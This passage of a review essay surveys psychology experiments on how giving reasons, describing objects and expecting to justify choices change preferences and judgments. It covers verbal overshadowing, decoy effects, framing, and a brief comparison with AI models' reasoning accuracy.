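More direct evidence about attributes that are hard to state comes from a task in which some answers are better than others. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) asked students how well pairs of stories matched. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A good analogy has different characters but the same plot. A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, buys the neighbour's computers and promises not to attack again. A superficial match has similar characters, an eagle and a sportsman, but the sportsman breaks his promise and kills the eagle with a bolt that carries her own feathers.

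The researchers expected a shared plot to be harder to describe than shared characters or single events, because a plot consists of several events and the causes that connect them. In the first experiment, 72 students had two minutes to read each pair of stories and three minutes for a second task. One group wrote the reasons for the rating they were about to give, another wrote what they remembered of the first story, and the third worked on a crossword. They then rated how well the stories matched from 1 to 5. The second experiment had 128 students and added a group that rated each pair straight after reading it.

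In the second experiment, an equation like the one for the faces gave the weight of each kind of similarity.

| Task before the rating | Weight on shared characters and objects | Weight on shared plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Crossword | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| Recalling the first story | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Giving reasons | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Students who gave reasons put less weight on the plot than the first two groups combined did (p = 0.03), and less than those who recalled the story did (p = 0.05). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The weight on characters and objects did not rise significantly. In the first experiment, both weights moved in the predicted directions, but neither change was significant.

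In the second experiment, students who gave their ratings immediately or after a crossword rated good analogies an average of about 0.95 points higher than superficial matches. Among students who gave reasons, the difference was 0.4 points, because they rated the superficial matches higher than the other students did and the analogies about the same.

What the students wrote fits the proposed explanation reasonably well. For each pair in the second experiment, they mentioned an average of 2.3 single events that the stories shared, such as one character attacking another, but only 0.46 shared plots. When they mentioned a shared plot, they were vague 81% of the time. They also listed more similarities than differences, 27 against 3.5 over the eight pairs, and gave higher ratings overall than the control students. In the first experiment, students who listed a larger proportion of similarities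 tended to give higher ratings (r = 0.40).

In the first experiment, however, the correlation between how much students wrote about shared plots and how well they told good analogies from superficial ones was only 0.09. It should have been higher if writing about an attribute gives it weight. Sieck and colleagues suggest that many of the students' claims about plots were mistaken, since 42% were about pairs whose plots did not match. The experiments therefore show that the task changed a group's average weights, but not that each person's weights followed what that person wrote.

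Recalling the first story also raised the ratings, though the effect was significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.06 in the second), so some of the increase seems to come from going over the stories again. The weight students gave the plot fell only when they had to give reasons.

### When giving reasons changes little

Under this explanation, giving reasons need not change a preference. If the first reasons that come to mind agree with a person's reaction, they give her no grounds for changing it. Wilson and colleagues expect change mainly when people know little about the object, when their feelings about it conflict with their beliefs, or when a contrary reason happens to be prominent.

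In a study of political attitudes by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989), people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The less knowledgeable people had thought of a mixture of favourable and unfavourable reasons, which was more likely to imply a new attitude. The knowledgeable people's reasons mostly supported the attitude they already had. In the poster experiment, too, most of the change came from women who had taken few art courses.

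How much giving reasons changes a preference also depends on the object. A person who likes a can opener probably likes it because it cuts cleanly and is comfortable to hold, and those are also the first reasons she would give. Even if she gives one of them too much weight, her ranking will often stay the same, because a can opener that does well on one often does well on the other. With a painting, the features that are easy to describe are more likely to differ from the ones that please her.

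McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the effect depends on the kind of task. They had people reason explicitly about an "intuitive" task and an "analytic" one, and measured the quality of their judgments objectively. Explicit reasoning made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. This agrees with the results for puzzles, where having to state a reason for each move helped people.

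A first reaction that is hard to explain is not always trustworthy. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, note that intuitions can be contaminated by influences people are unaware of, including automatic prejudice. Giving such an influence less weight would be an improvement. Wilson and colleagues' prediction that asking for reasons does harm depends on their assumption that people who aren't asked usually weight attributes in a way that suits them.

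*Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) describes a proposal by Dijkstra, van der Pligt and van Kleef (2013) that distinguishes practical experience from knowledge that people can put into words. Experts have both, so explaining doesn't harm their judgment. People with experience but no vocabulary for it are easily misled by their own explanations. People who have learned the concepts but had little practice may benefit from applying them deliberately. Beginners have neither kind and judge equally badly whether or not they give reasons.

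Leisti and Häkkinen suggest that people recruited at universities may have seen a fair amount of art without learning to talk about it, which would make them especially likely to be misled when asked to justify a preference. Some of the evidence for this effect may therefore apply more to such people than to beginners in general.

In Leisti and Häkkinen's own experiments, the relevant attributes were few and easy to name. Students saw two versions of a photograph and chose the one they would rather have in an album. The versions differed in blur, graininess, brightness and colour balance. Each student compared 11 versions in all 55 possible pairs, then did the same with a second photograph. The researchers counted intransitive choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce about 41 of these per photograph.

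In one experiment, 62 students explained every choice, and the typical number of circles fell from about 14 for the first photograph to about 9 for the second (p = 0.012). In a separate experiment, 63 students chose without explaining, and the number fell from about 14 to about 11, which was not significant (p = 0.11). The students who explained their choices also came to weight their most important attribute more consistently, which accounted for most of the improvement.

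Leisti and Häkkinen conclude that explaining helped people learn what they wanted. The comparison between experiments gives this limited support, because a significant fall in one and a non-significant fall in another don't show that the two falls differ significantly. In their first experiment, students who began without explaining became more consistent when they started, but students who began by explaining did not become less consistent when they stopped. This offers some further support because it fits a lasting benefit from explaining, though practice could also have contributed.

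Explaining at least did not make these preferences less stable, whereas it apparently did for the faces. This difference makes sense if giving reasons changes the weights people give to attributes mainly when the important ones are hard to describe, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For instance, the students compared two photographs side by side, while participants in the face studies rated how much they liked each face.

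### Whether people know their own weights

The explanation of the poster results assumes that people can't readily say how they weight attributes. If the woman in front of the Monet knew that atmosphere mattered most to her, she could mention it first, and her reasons would no longer be a biased sample. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this assumption in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) and found that people often know their weights well.

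The researchers recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, rated on attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

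In the two studies of homes, the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For films, it averaged 0.57. The researchers also described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and none predicted more than 0.80.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. The studies also allowed for other shortcuts, such as treating all the attributes a person cares about as equally important. Only 40% of participants across the studies used graded weights and graded scores, as the standard formula assumes. Earlier research had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people look less aware of their own choices than they were.

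People could work out their weights afterwards by looking back over their choices, as an outsider would. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Some private knowledge gave the choosers an advantage. Introspection is the most obvious source, though Morris and colleagues acknowledge that memories of past choices might also help.

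These results count against the general claim that people don't know how much weight they give to different attributes. They are harder to apply to jams and posters, because participants saw every option as a table of named attributes and reported their weights by going through the same list. They didn't have to find the attributes or put them into words themselves. A woman writing half a page about a Monet might not think of "atmosphere", even if she would recognise it on a list as very important to her.

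The instructions may also have made participants' reports of their weights more accurate, because they told participants from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants reported their weights only after the last choice, so the studies show how accurate such reports can be, but not whether making them would have changed the choices.

Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody presents it explicitly. The lower accuracy for films doesn't settle whether this is true, because the films also appeared in tables and far fewer participants relied on a single attribute. A better test would show people photographs of homes or film trailers, then ask what had mattered to them without supplying a list. Before showing the list of attributes, the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words how they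 had chosen. Those descriptions are some of the relevant evidence, but the published analysis doesn't include them.

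## Verbal overshadowing and whether it affects preferences

In verbal overshadowing, describing something impairs later non-verbal memory or judgment of it. The effect bears on preferences because people who give reasons for liking something also have to describe it. Someone who explains why they like a wine, for example, must say something about how it tastes. If describing the taste were enough to change how much they like the wine, asking for reasons would be only one of several ways to produce the change. In *Why do words hurt?*, Chin and Schooler (2008) count the jam experiment as a case of verbal overshadowing.

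### The robbery video and its replication

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some people then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a photo lineup, those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to succeed.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) sought a more reliable estimate in *Registered replication report*. They repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original 44-second video and eight-person lineup. Participants spent five minutes either describing all the robber's facial features or naming countries and capitals. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword. At the lineup, they could answer that the robber was not present.

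The shared instructions put the tasks in the wrong order. In the first experiment of 1990, people waited 20 minutes after the video, wrote the description and went straight to the lineup. The new instructions put the description immediately after the video, followed by the crossword. This order happened to resemble the fourth experiment of 1990, which used a ten-minute wait. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 laboratories then reran the study in the intended order.

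| When people described the robber | Laboratories | Drop in 1990 | Drop in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, 20 minutes before the lineup | 31 | 22 points | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the lineup | 22 | 25 points | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

With the original timing, all 22 laboratories found a drop, with estimates ranging from 10.6 to 29.0 points. When participants gave the description straight after the video, every laboratory's interval included zero, and the researchers detected the effect only when they combined the laboratories' results. If about half of participants normally pick the robber, a study needs about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point drop, but only about 150 for a 16-point drop.

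The two orders differ by 12.3 points, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 17.5, so timing clearly matters. The reason is less clear because changing the order changed both the delay before the description and the delay between the description and the lineup. A description may do harm only for a short time, in which case most of the harm wore off during the 20 minutes of crossword. Or it may do more harm when people write it from a memory that has already faded. Alogna and colleagues point out that the answer matters to the police. Witnesses rarely go straight from a description to a lineup, but they usually describe the suspect some time after the crime. To separate the effects of the two delays, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other constant.

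Preference experiments, including the one with jams, tend to use the order that did more damage, with the rating soon after the writing.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the description replaces the memory, so people later rely on what they wrote, which is a poor record of a face. In support, Chin and Schooler cite a study by Meissner and colleagues in which the impairment was greatest when people had to fill 25 lines with description, even if they felt they were guessing. In another study, people who produced more incorrect details recognised the face less well. But many experiments have found no correlation between the quality of a description and later recognition. Describing one face can also impair memory for a different face that was not described, which a faulty description of the first face can hardly explain.

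Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, favours the explanation that describing shifts attention from the whole to its parts. People recognise faces largely by how the features fit together but describe them one feature at a time. They may still be looking for single features when they reach the lineup. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar loss without any description. After the robbery video, they showed people large letters made up of small ones. People who reported the small letters then recognised the robber less often than a control group, and people who reported the large letters recognised him more often. In an experiment by Finger, listening to music or completing a maze after the description removed the loss. In a study by MacLin, describing a face in terms of personality, which doesn't require attending to separate features, had no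 effect.

This evidence is indirect. Chin and Schooler noted in 2008 that surprisingly little research had tried to measure the shift itself, for example by checking whether people who have just described a face are quicker to notice the small letters.

Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that describing the robber simply makes people more cautious. They struggle to describe him, doubt their memory, and say he isn't in the lineup. This should make them less accurate when he is in the lineup and more accurate when he isn't, and Clare and Lewandowsky found both effects. They found no loss of accuracy when people had to pick someone, but other researchers have.

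The replication offers some support for the idea that describing the robber makes people more cautious about picking anyone. Among people who got the lineup wrong, those who had described the robber were more likely to have picked nobody rather than an innocent face. The difference was 11.5 points with the early description and 15.5 points with the late one. Alogna and colleagues say that a distorted memory could also produce this pattern, and that testing people with lineups that don't include the robber would help to decide between the two explanations.

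An example shows how far caution alone might go. Suppose that 50% of the control group pick the robber, 30% a wrong face and 20% nobody. Applying the replication's average differences to these starting figures gives:

| | Robber | Wrong face | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Early description | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Late description | 33.7% | 29.5% | 36.8% |

People who describe the robber early pick both him and wrong faces about four percentage points less often, as they would if they had only become more reluctant to pick anyone. People who describe him late pick him 16 points less often but pick wrong faces almost as often as before. Greater caution should have reduced both, so describing him late probably also made them worse at recognising him.

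Each of the three explanations may hold in different situations. *When do words hurt?* argues that several processes produce the effect, and notes that the demands of the final memory task can weaken or reverse it.

### What the explanations predict for liking

Researchers can call a lower score on a lineup test an impairment because an identification is either right or wrong. A liking rating has no correct answer, so the three explanations can predict only that it will change, and how. Researchers proposed all three mainly for memory, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation.

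| Explanation | Recognition | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| The description replaces the memory | People do worse on what they described, especially if they described it badly | Ratings from memory follow the description, but ratings with the object in view change little |
| Attention shifts to the parts | People also do worse on things they didn't describe, until the shift wears off | Objects that people like as a whole lose ground, even in view and even if nobody described them |
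| People become more cautious | People pick fewer faces of any kind | Ratings move towards the middle of the scale, but their order stays the same |

The poster experiment fits two of these predictions badly, because the women wrote with the posters in view and their ratings didn't bunch in the middle. Describing the posters may still have shifted their attention to the parts. That would change how much each attribute counts, much as Wilson and colleagues propose, but it could happen without the women giving any reasons.

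### Memory for wine

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested whether describing a taste makes it harder to recognise. They had 107 participants: 39 novices, who drank red wine less than once a month; 43 regular drinkers with little or no training; and 25 experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade.

Participants had a minute to taste a red wine from an opaque, covered cup. For the next four minutes they either worked on a crossword or described the wine so precisely that someone else could match it to the description. They then tasted four wines, one of which was the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the same. Melcher and Schooler calculated

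score = rating of the original wine − average rating of the other three

so a perfect answer scores 6, and someone who can't tell the wines apart scores about 0.

Describing the wine lowered recognition scores only among the regular drinkers. The drop was about 0.8 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.4, estimated from the published test statistic. The experts' scores hardly changed, and the novices did somewhat better after describing (p < 0.07). Melcher and Schooler attribute this pattern to a mismatch between palate and vocabulary. Without a description to write, the regular drinkers recognised wines about as well as the experts, but on a short quiz about wine terms and facts they averaged 1.9 points out of 4, compared with 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the novices.

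The correlations support the same conclusion. Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often were better at recognising the wine (r = 0.40). Among those who described the wine, quiz score predicted recognition better than drinking frequency did (r = 0.39). Describing the wine seems to have made people rely more on what they could say about wine and less on what they could taste.

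People chose how much wine to drink and whether to study it, so the three groups may have differed in other ways. Melcher and Schooler later ran an experiment with mushrooms in which they trained the participants. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition after perceptual training and improved it after conceptual training. This supports the same account without relying on self-selected groups.

The result for wine is still fragile, since it appeared in only the first of two trials. In a later experiment modelled on this one, novices and regular drinkers both recognised wines better after describing them. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* also limits how much vocabulary can explain. It compared 24 experts with 24 novices, half of whom named what they smelled. The experts remembered wines better than the novices did, but not other smells.

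None of these experiments measured how much anyone liked the wine. A regular drinker who can no longer pick out the first glass might still enjoy it as much as before.

### Liking for art

The best evidence about liking comes from studies of paintings. McGlone, Kobrynowicz and Alexander (2005), in *A certain Je Ne Sais Quoi*, asked art novices and experts to rate how much they liked abstract works and figurative works, which have features that are easy to name. Novices who had to give reasons rated the abstract works lower than novices who didn't, but their ratings of the figurative works did not fall. Giving reasons did not affect the experts' ratings. Wine experts were similarly unaffected by describing wine, though that research measured memory rather than liking.

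A second experiment tested whether the particular reasons mattered. Novices gave reasons for liking or disliking one abstract work, then judged another they had not discussed. Their judgments of the second work changed too. The same happened with novices who had only tried to describe their perceptual experience of the first work.

This finding is the most direct evidence that description alone can affect liking, and it suggests a general shift in how people look. But both paintings were abstract, so someone who has just written that the first has no recognisable subject may dislike the second for the same reason. A better test would follow the painting with something different, such as a piece of music.

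*Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment by Ayumi Yamada which suggests that what people say also matters. Yamada showed 129 students two Mondrian paintings, *Woods near Oele*, which depicts trees, and the abstract *New York City*. Some students gave reasons for liking the paintings, some gave reasons for disliking them, and the rest only looked. They all then named their favourite. Giving reasons for liking the paintings moved students towards *Woods near Oele*, while giving reasons for disliking them moved students towards *New York City*.

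If talking about the paintings had only shifted attention to their parts, both questions should have moved students in the same direction. Yamada's explanation is that a representational painting is easier to talk about, so students could more easily find things in it to praise or criticise. This fits the idea that easily stated attributes gain weight, and adds that the extra weight can count against an object.

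### Describing a wine without giving reasons

The two effects are easiest to distinguish when someone describes a thing without evaluating it. For example, a man might write that a wine is dark and sour at first, with a taste of cherries and a dry finish, without saying whether the sourness is a fault. If he were analysing his reasons, he would have to add that he likes the cherries and would prefer less sourness, and he may then adopt the opinion those remarks imply.

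An experiment could randomly assign people to describe a wine, give reasons for liking or disliking it, or do a crossword, and then have everyone rate the wine. If describing the wine changed the ratings as much as giving reasons did, naming its features would be enough to change a preference. If only giving reasons changed the ratings, the change would depend on evaluating the wine.

In practice people mix the two. Melcher and Schooler asked participants to describe the wine's taste, smell, feel and associations, but some also wrote that they did not like it, and the researchers had to count such remarks separately. The novices who described their perceptions in the art experiment may have done the same. A convincing test would therefore have to check the descriptions for opinions and see whether ratings still change among people who expressed none.

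### Evidence for one mechanism or two

If a single mechanism caused both verbal overshadowing and the change in preferences, the two effects would respond alike to the same conditions. Describing an object without giving reasons would shift liking in the same direction as giving reasons does, and the effects of both would spread to objects that people hadn't discussed. Spending a few minutes listening to music or solving a maze before the rating would remove the change in liking, as it removed the loss of memory for faces. People whose recognition suffered most would also tend to change their preferences most.

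If verbal overshadowing and the effect of giving reasons have different mechanisms, each should be able to occur without the other. Describing something might impair people's recognition of it without changing how much they like it, and giving reasons might change liking even after a maze task has restored people's usual way of looking. What people wrote would also matter more for liking than for recognition.

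Results give some support to each view. The change in liking for a second, undiscussed painting favours a shared shift of attention, while Yamada's result favours a separate role for the reasons themselves. The posters also favour a separate role, because what women wrote about them closely matched their ratings, whereas the quality of a description often fails to predict recognition. This comparison is loose, because the poster research measured how favourable the writing was and the recognition research measured how accurate it was.

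*Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality* reports a study in which people rated eight Olympic dives twice, 30 minutes apart, once while analysing their reasons and once without. Analysing their reasons made their ratings worse, measured against the Olympic judges' scores, even when they had already rated the same dives without doing so.

The most plausible explanation at present is that describing an object can shift attention to its parts, and that giving reasons can then change the preference further through the opinion those reasons imply. No experiment appears to have tested this directly by studying description, reasons, recognition and liking together.

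### A parallel in AI models

Written step-by-step reasoning also lowers AI models' accuracy on some tasks where verbal thinking hurts people's performance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports this for face recognition, learning an artificial grammar and learning from examples. Newer results come from tasks less similar to those that hurt people. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, turning on written reasoning lowered one Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy at judging intent from 73.75% to 66.5%. But reasoning helped most where the text was ambiguous, whereas verbal thinking hurts people's performance most when the material is hard to put into words. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning hurt one model on some letter-by-letter tasks and made almost no difference to another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal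 Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites several tasks on which models that reason in images or internal numerical states do better than models that reason in words. These results all concern accuracy, so they don't show whether writing out reasons changes which of two answers a model prefers.

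## Expecting to justify a choice to someone else

In the poster experiment, the women wrote their reasons on sheets that the experimenter threw away. Outside the laboratory, people more often have to give their reasons to someone, such as a manager, a spouse or the supervisor who reviews an annotator's rationales. People who expect this look for reasons that the other person will accept. These may not be the first reasons they think of, and may have little to do with what they like.

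*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability, the expectation of having to justify a choice to someone else, reduces bias, increases it or makes no difference. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the effect depends on who has to answer to whom, for what and under what rules.

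One such rule sets whether people answer for the outcome or the process. A fund manager under outcome accountability answers for how much money her investments made, while under process accountability she answers for how she chose them, however they turned out. In the forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their outcomes. This distinction is hard to apply to preferences, because nobody can check whether a woman who prefers the Monet got it right. She can only defend the choice itself or the way she reached it.

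### Known and unknown audiences

It also matters whether people know what their audience thinks. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) had 325 people take positions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. They promised one group confidentiality and told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Depending on the group, this partner was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half wrote them down afterwards.

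Among people who wrote first, opinions moved towards the partner's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, the confidential group averaged 4.80, people who expected a liberal partner 5.49, and those who expected a conservative one 4.37. People who didn't know their partner's views averaged 4.68, but their thoughts were more complex. They scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 in the confidential group, on a seven-point measure of how many sides of an issue a person recognises and connects. Tetlock and colleagues think these people were anticipating objections from a critic whose position they couldn't guess.

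People who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts did not shift significantly towards their partner's views. Among them, those who expected to justify themselves wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than the confidential group did, and seem to have been defending a position they had already taken.

Some of the shift may have been politeness, since participants signed their ratings and knew the partner would see them. The written thoughts are better evidence of a real change because the researchers had promised to keep them confidential. People who wrote their thoughts first and expected a liberal partner averaged 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 in the confidential group. Controlling for these thoughts reduced the shift in opinions but did not remove it, so people may have changed their minds somewhat and also tailored what they said to the partner.

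### The attraction and compromise effects

Someone who doesn't know an audience's tastes can still look for an argument that holds whatever those tastes are. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether people do this when they choose between products. One set of products was two six-packs of beer:

- a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65
- a $2.80 beer with a quality rating of 75

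Whether the better beer is worth another 90 cents is a matter of taste. If the shop adds a $3.10 beer with a rating of 75, hardly anyone will buy it, because it costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better. But it gives buyers of the $2.80 beer a way to justify their choice, since that beer is clearly a better deal than the new one. The $1.90 beer doesn't have this advantage, because its quality is lower than the new beer's. Researchers call an added option a decoy if it is clearly inferior to one existing option but not to that option's rival. The attraction effect is the rise in the share of people who choose the option that is clearly better than the decoy once the decoy is added.

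The weighted sum used earlier can't produce this effect. Adding a third beer doesn't change the weights or the scores of the first two, so their order should stay the same.

The compromise effect is the rise in an option's share of choices when it becomes the middle one. In Simonson's experiment, students chose from three televisions, two of which were a $299 set with a picture rating of 80 and a $350 set rated 85. When the third was a $503 set rated 100, 23% chose the $299 set. When the third was a $146 set rated 65, the $299 set was in the middle and 48% chose it.

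The main experiment had 372 marketing students from three universities. Simonson promised half of them confidentiality. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire and initial each page of choices. They read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their decisions. Within each group, students saw different versions of each product set. The table shows how often students chose each option from the original pair, and how often they chose it when the set included a decoy inferior to it.

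| Option | Confidential, no decoy | Confidential, decoy | Might have to justify, no decoy | Might have to justify, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | 36% | 42% | 27% | 44% |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | 64% | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| Car with a smoother ride, 24 mpg | 33% | 59% | 44% | 65% |
| Car with a rougher ride, 33 mpg | 67% | 69% | 56% | 83% |

The decoy raised an option's share by an average of about 9 percentage points when choices were confidential and about 20 when students might have to justify them. The increase was larger under justification for every option except the car with the smoother ride. Simonson instead compared an option's share when it had the decoy with its share when its rival had the decoy. By that measure, the prospect of justification increased the effect for all four options, by an average of 17 points.

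Simonson also fitted a logit model, in which each influence adds to the logarithm of the odds that a student chooses an option:

0.82U + 1.17D + 0.44DJ

Here U is the option's value according to the student's own ratings of the attributes, D is 1 if the option has a decoy, and J is 1 if the student might have to justify the choice. A decoy therefore multiplies the odds by e^1.17, or about 3.2, when choices are confidential, and by e^1.61, or about 5.0, when students might have to justify them. If two options would otherwise be equally popular and nobody takes the decoy, the option with the decoy gets 76% of confidential choices and 83% of those that students might have to justify. The prospect of justification multiplies the decoy's effect on the odds by about 1.55, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.25.

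This extra effect came from fairly mild pressure. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the justification group rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group.

Justification had a less clear influence on the compromise effect. Options gained an average of 17.5 points when they were in the middle, and expecting to justify the choice added a nonsignificant 2.6 points. This expectation had strengthened the effect significantly in an earlier pilot with 147 students. It also did so among the students at Simonson's own university, where the instructions had made a stronger impression. In *Context Effects without a Context*, Chernev (2005) found that the influence of justification on this effect also depends on whether an option's attributes are balanced, which can itself be a reason for choosing it.

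Another of Simonson's studies suggests why the two effects differ. A hundred other students predicted how a class would receive each choice. They expected less criticism for choosing either an option that beat a decoy or a middle option, but thought only the first would be easier to justify. Some described people who tend to choose the middle as "wishy washy". A person who wants to avoid criticism may therefore choose differently from one who wants a good argument.

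Simonson also had students think aloud while choosing, when they did not expect to justify their choices. One student, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, first chose the closest of three. The student then noticed that another supermarket was both closer and better stocked than the third, and switched to it. The comparison with the third supermarket had outweighed the student's stated priorities.

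In most later experiments, having to justify a choice to others didn't protect people from decoys. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that a decoy affected choices only when people expected to have to justify them. Park and Kim (2005), in *The Effects of Decoys on Preference Shifts*, found that when people stated their preferences straight after reading about the products, the decoy influenced them through the justification they gave for their choice. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, ran two experiments with 62 and 242 people. Prompting people to consider whether they might regret their choice eliminated the decoy's effect, but making them accountable to others did not reduce it. Connolly and colleagues suggest that being better than a decoy is a weak reason to choose an option, and that it may satisfy an outsider but not someone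 who examines it critically.

### Practical and pleasurable goods

People may also find it easier to defend buying something useful than something enjoyable. In *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, Okada (2005) argues that pleasures bring some guilt and have benefits that are harder to quantify. The need to justify a pleasure should be greatest when it is offered alongside a practical alternative.

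Okada obtained a restaurant's dessert orders for three consecutive Tuesdays. When the menu offered only a rich cheesecake with Irish cream and chocolate, 26 of 86 diners ordered it (30%). When it offered only a low-fat cheesecake, 23 of 83 did (28%). When it offered both to about 87 diners, 30 ordered the low-fat one and 18 the rich one, and the kitchen ran out of the low-fat one. This is weak evidence because each menu ran for only one evening, and the low-fat cake was always listed second when both were available.

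In a later controlled experiment, 80 students considered a $50 certificate for a restaurant dinner and a $50 certificate for groceries. They completed four tasks in sessions three weeks apart.

| Task | Dinner | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each certificate separately (0 to 18) | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Choose one | 44% | 56% |
| Say which one they hope a friend will choose for them | 59% | 41% |

The students rated dinner higher, but most chose groceries. When a friend was responsible for the decision, most hoped for dinner. Okada takes this as evidence that students did not choose dinner because they would have had to justify it, if only to themselves. The 15-point difference between choosing and hoping fits this explanation, since the options were the same in both tasks.

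The majority for groceries was not significant by itself, and Okada did not test the 15-point difference directly. No one told the students they would have to explain their choice, so we can only infer that they felt a need to justify it. A certificate chosen by a friend also resembles a gift, and people may want more indulgent things as gifts for other reasons. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about accountability than Simonson's, in which he varied the audience.

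### Justifications that changed little

If giving reasons makes people think harder, it might protect them from superficial influences such as framing, where describing the same options differently leads to different choices. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read that 200 will be saved, and the gamble when they read that 400 will die.

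LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave such problems to 365 Princeton students. Half had to add a brief rationale for each choice, and the others only marked their preference. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% took the gamble when the wording described lives saved and 68% when it described deaths.

Asking for a rationale did not reduce these effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests of whether giving a rationale, or a student's general enjoyment of thinking, changed them. Only one test was significant, and it showed a stronger effect among students who gave a rationale. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the wording affected these students but had no significant effect on those who didn't give one.

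Their explanation is that thinking harder doesn't help people who have seen only one description. A student who reads that 400 people will die thinks in terms of deaths and finds good reasons to gamble. Earlier results were mixed. Miller and Fagley (1991) found a framing effect only among people who did not give a rationale, but several of their problems showed no effect in either group. Sieck and Yates (1997) found that the effect shrank, but only after people had spent 50 minutes considering the problem.

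In a problem about two political candidates, 56% of students who gave no rationale voted for one of them, Carl, compared with 40% of those who gave one (p < 0.005). A difference this reliable would appear by chance in at least one of seven problems less than 4% of the time. LeBoeuf and Shafir considered the difference of little theoretical interest, but it suggests that giving a short rationale can shift a preference without making it less dependent on how the problem is framed.

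Two experiments in Berlin and Basel in 2017 found even less change. Participants learned to estimate the toxicity of imaginary bugs from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates and saw the correct answer after each one. Some participants had to explain 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, so that a stranger could reproduce them. The better the stranger did, the greater the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

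The researchers expected explaining to encourage participants to weigh up the features one by one instead of recalling similar bugs. They predicted that this would reduce accuracy in Berlin, where the features combined by multiplication, and improve it in Basel, where they combined by addition. Neither happened. When the 144 Berlin participants judged new bugs, the results were between five and six times as likely if explaining had no effect as if it had one. For the 110 in Basel, the results were about eleven times as likely under no effect as under an improvement. Explaining did not change which strategy people used either. It only made them slightly less confident in the estimates they had just explained, by about 0.2 standard deviations in Berlin.

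### Audience, timing and correct answers

The experiments differ in who would receive the justification, when people had to supply it, and whether the task had a correct answer.

| Task | Audience | Timing of the justification | Correct answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues | A partner with known or unknown views | Expected before stating an opinion | No | Shift towards a known partner, if people wrote first |
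| Beers and cars | Classmates with unknown tastes | Expected before choosing | No | Stronger attraction effect |
| Dinner or groceries | None stated | No explicit request | No | More choices of groceries than when a friend chose |
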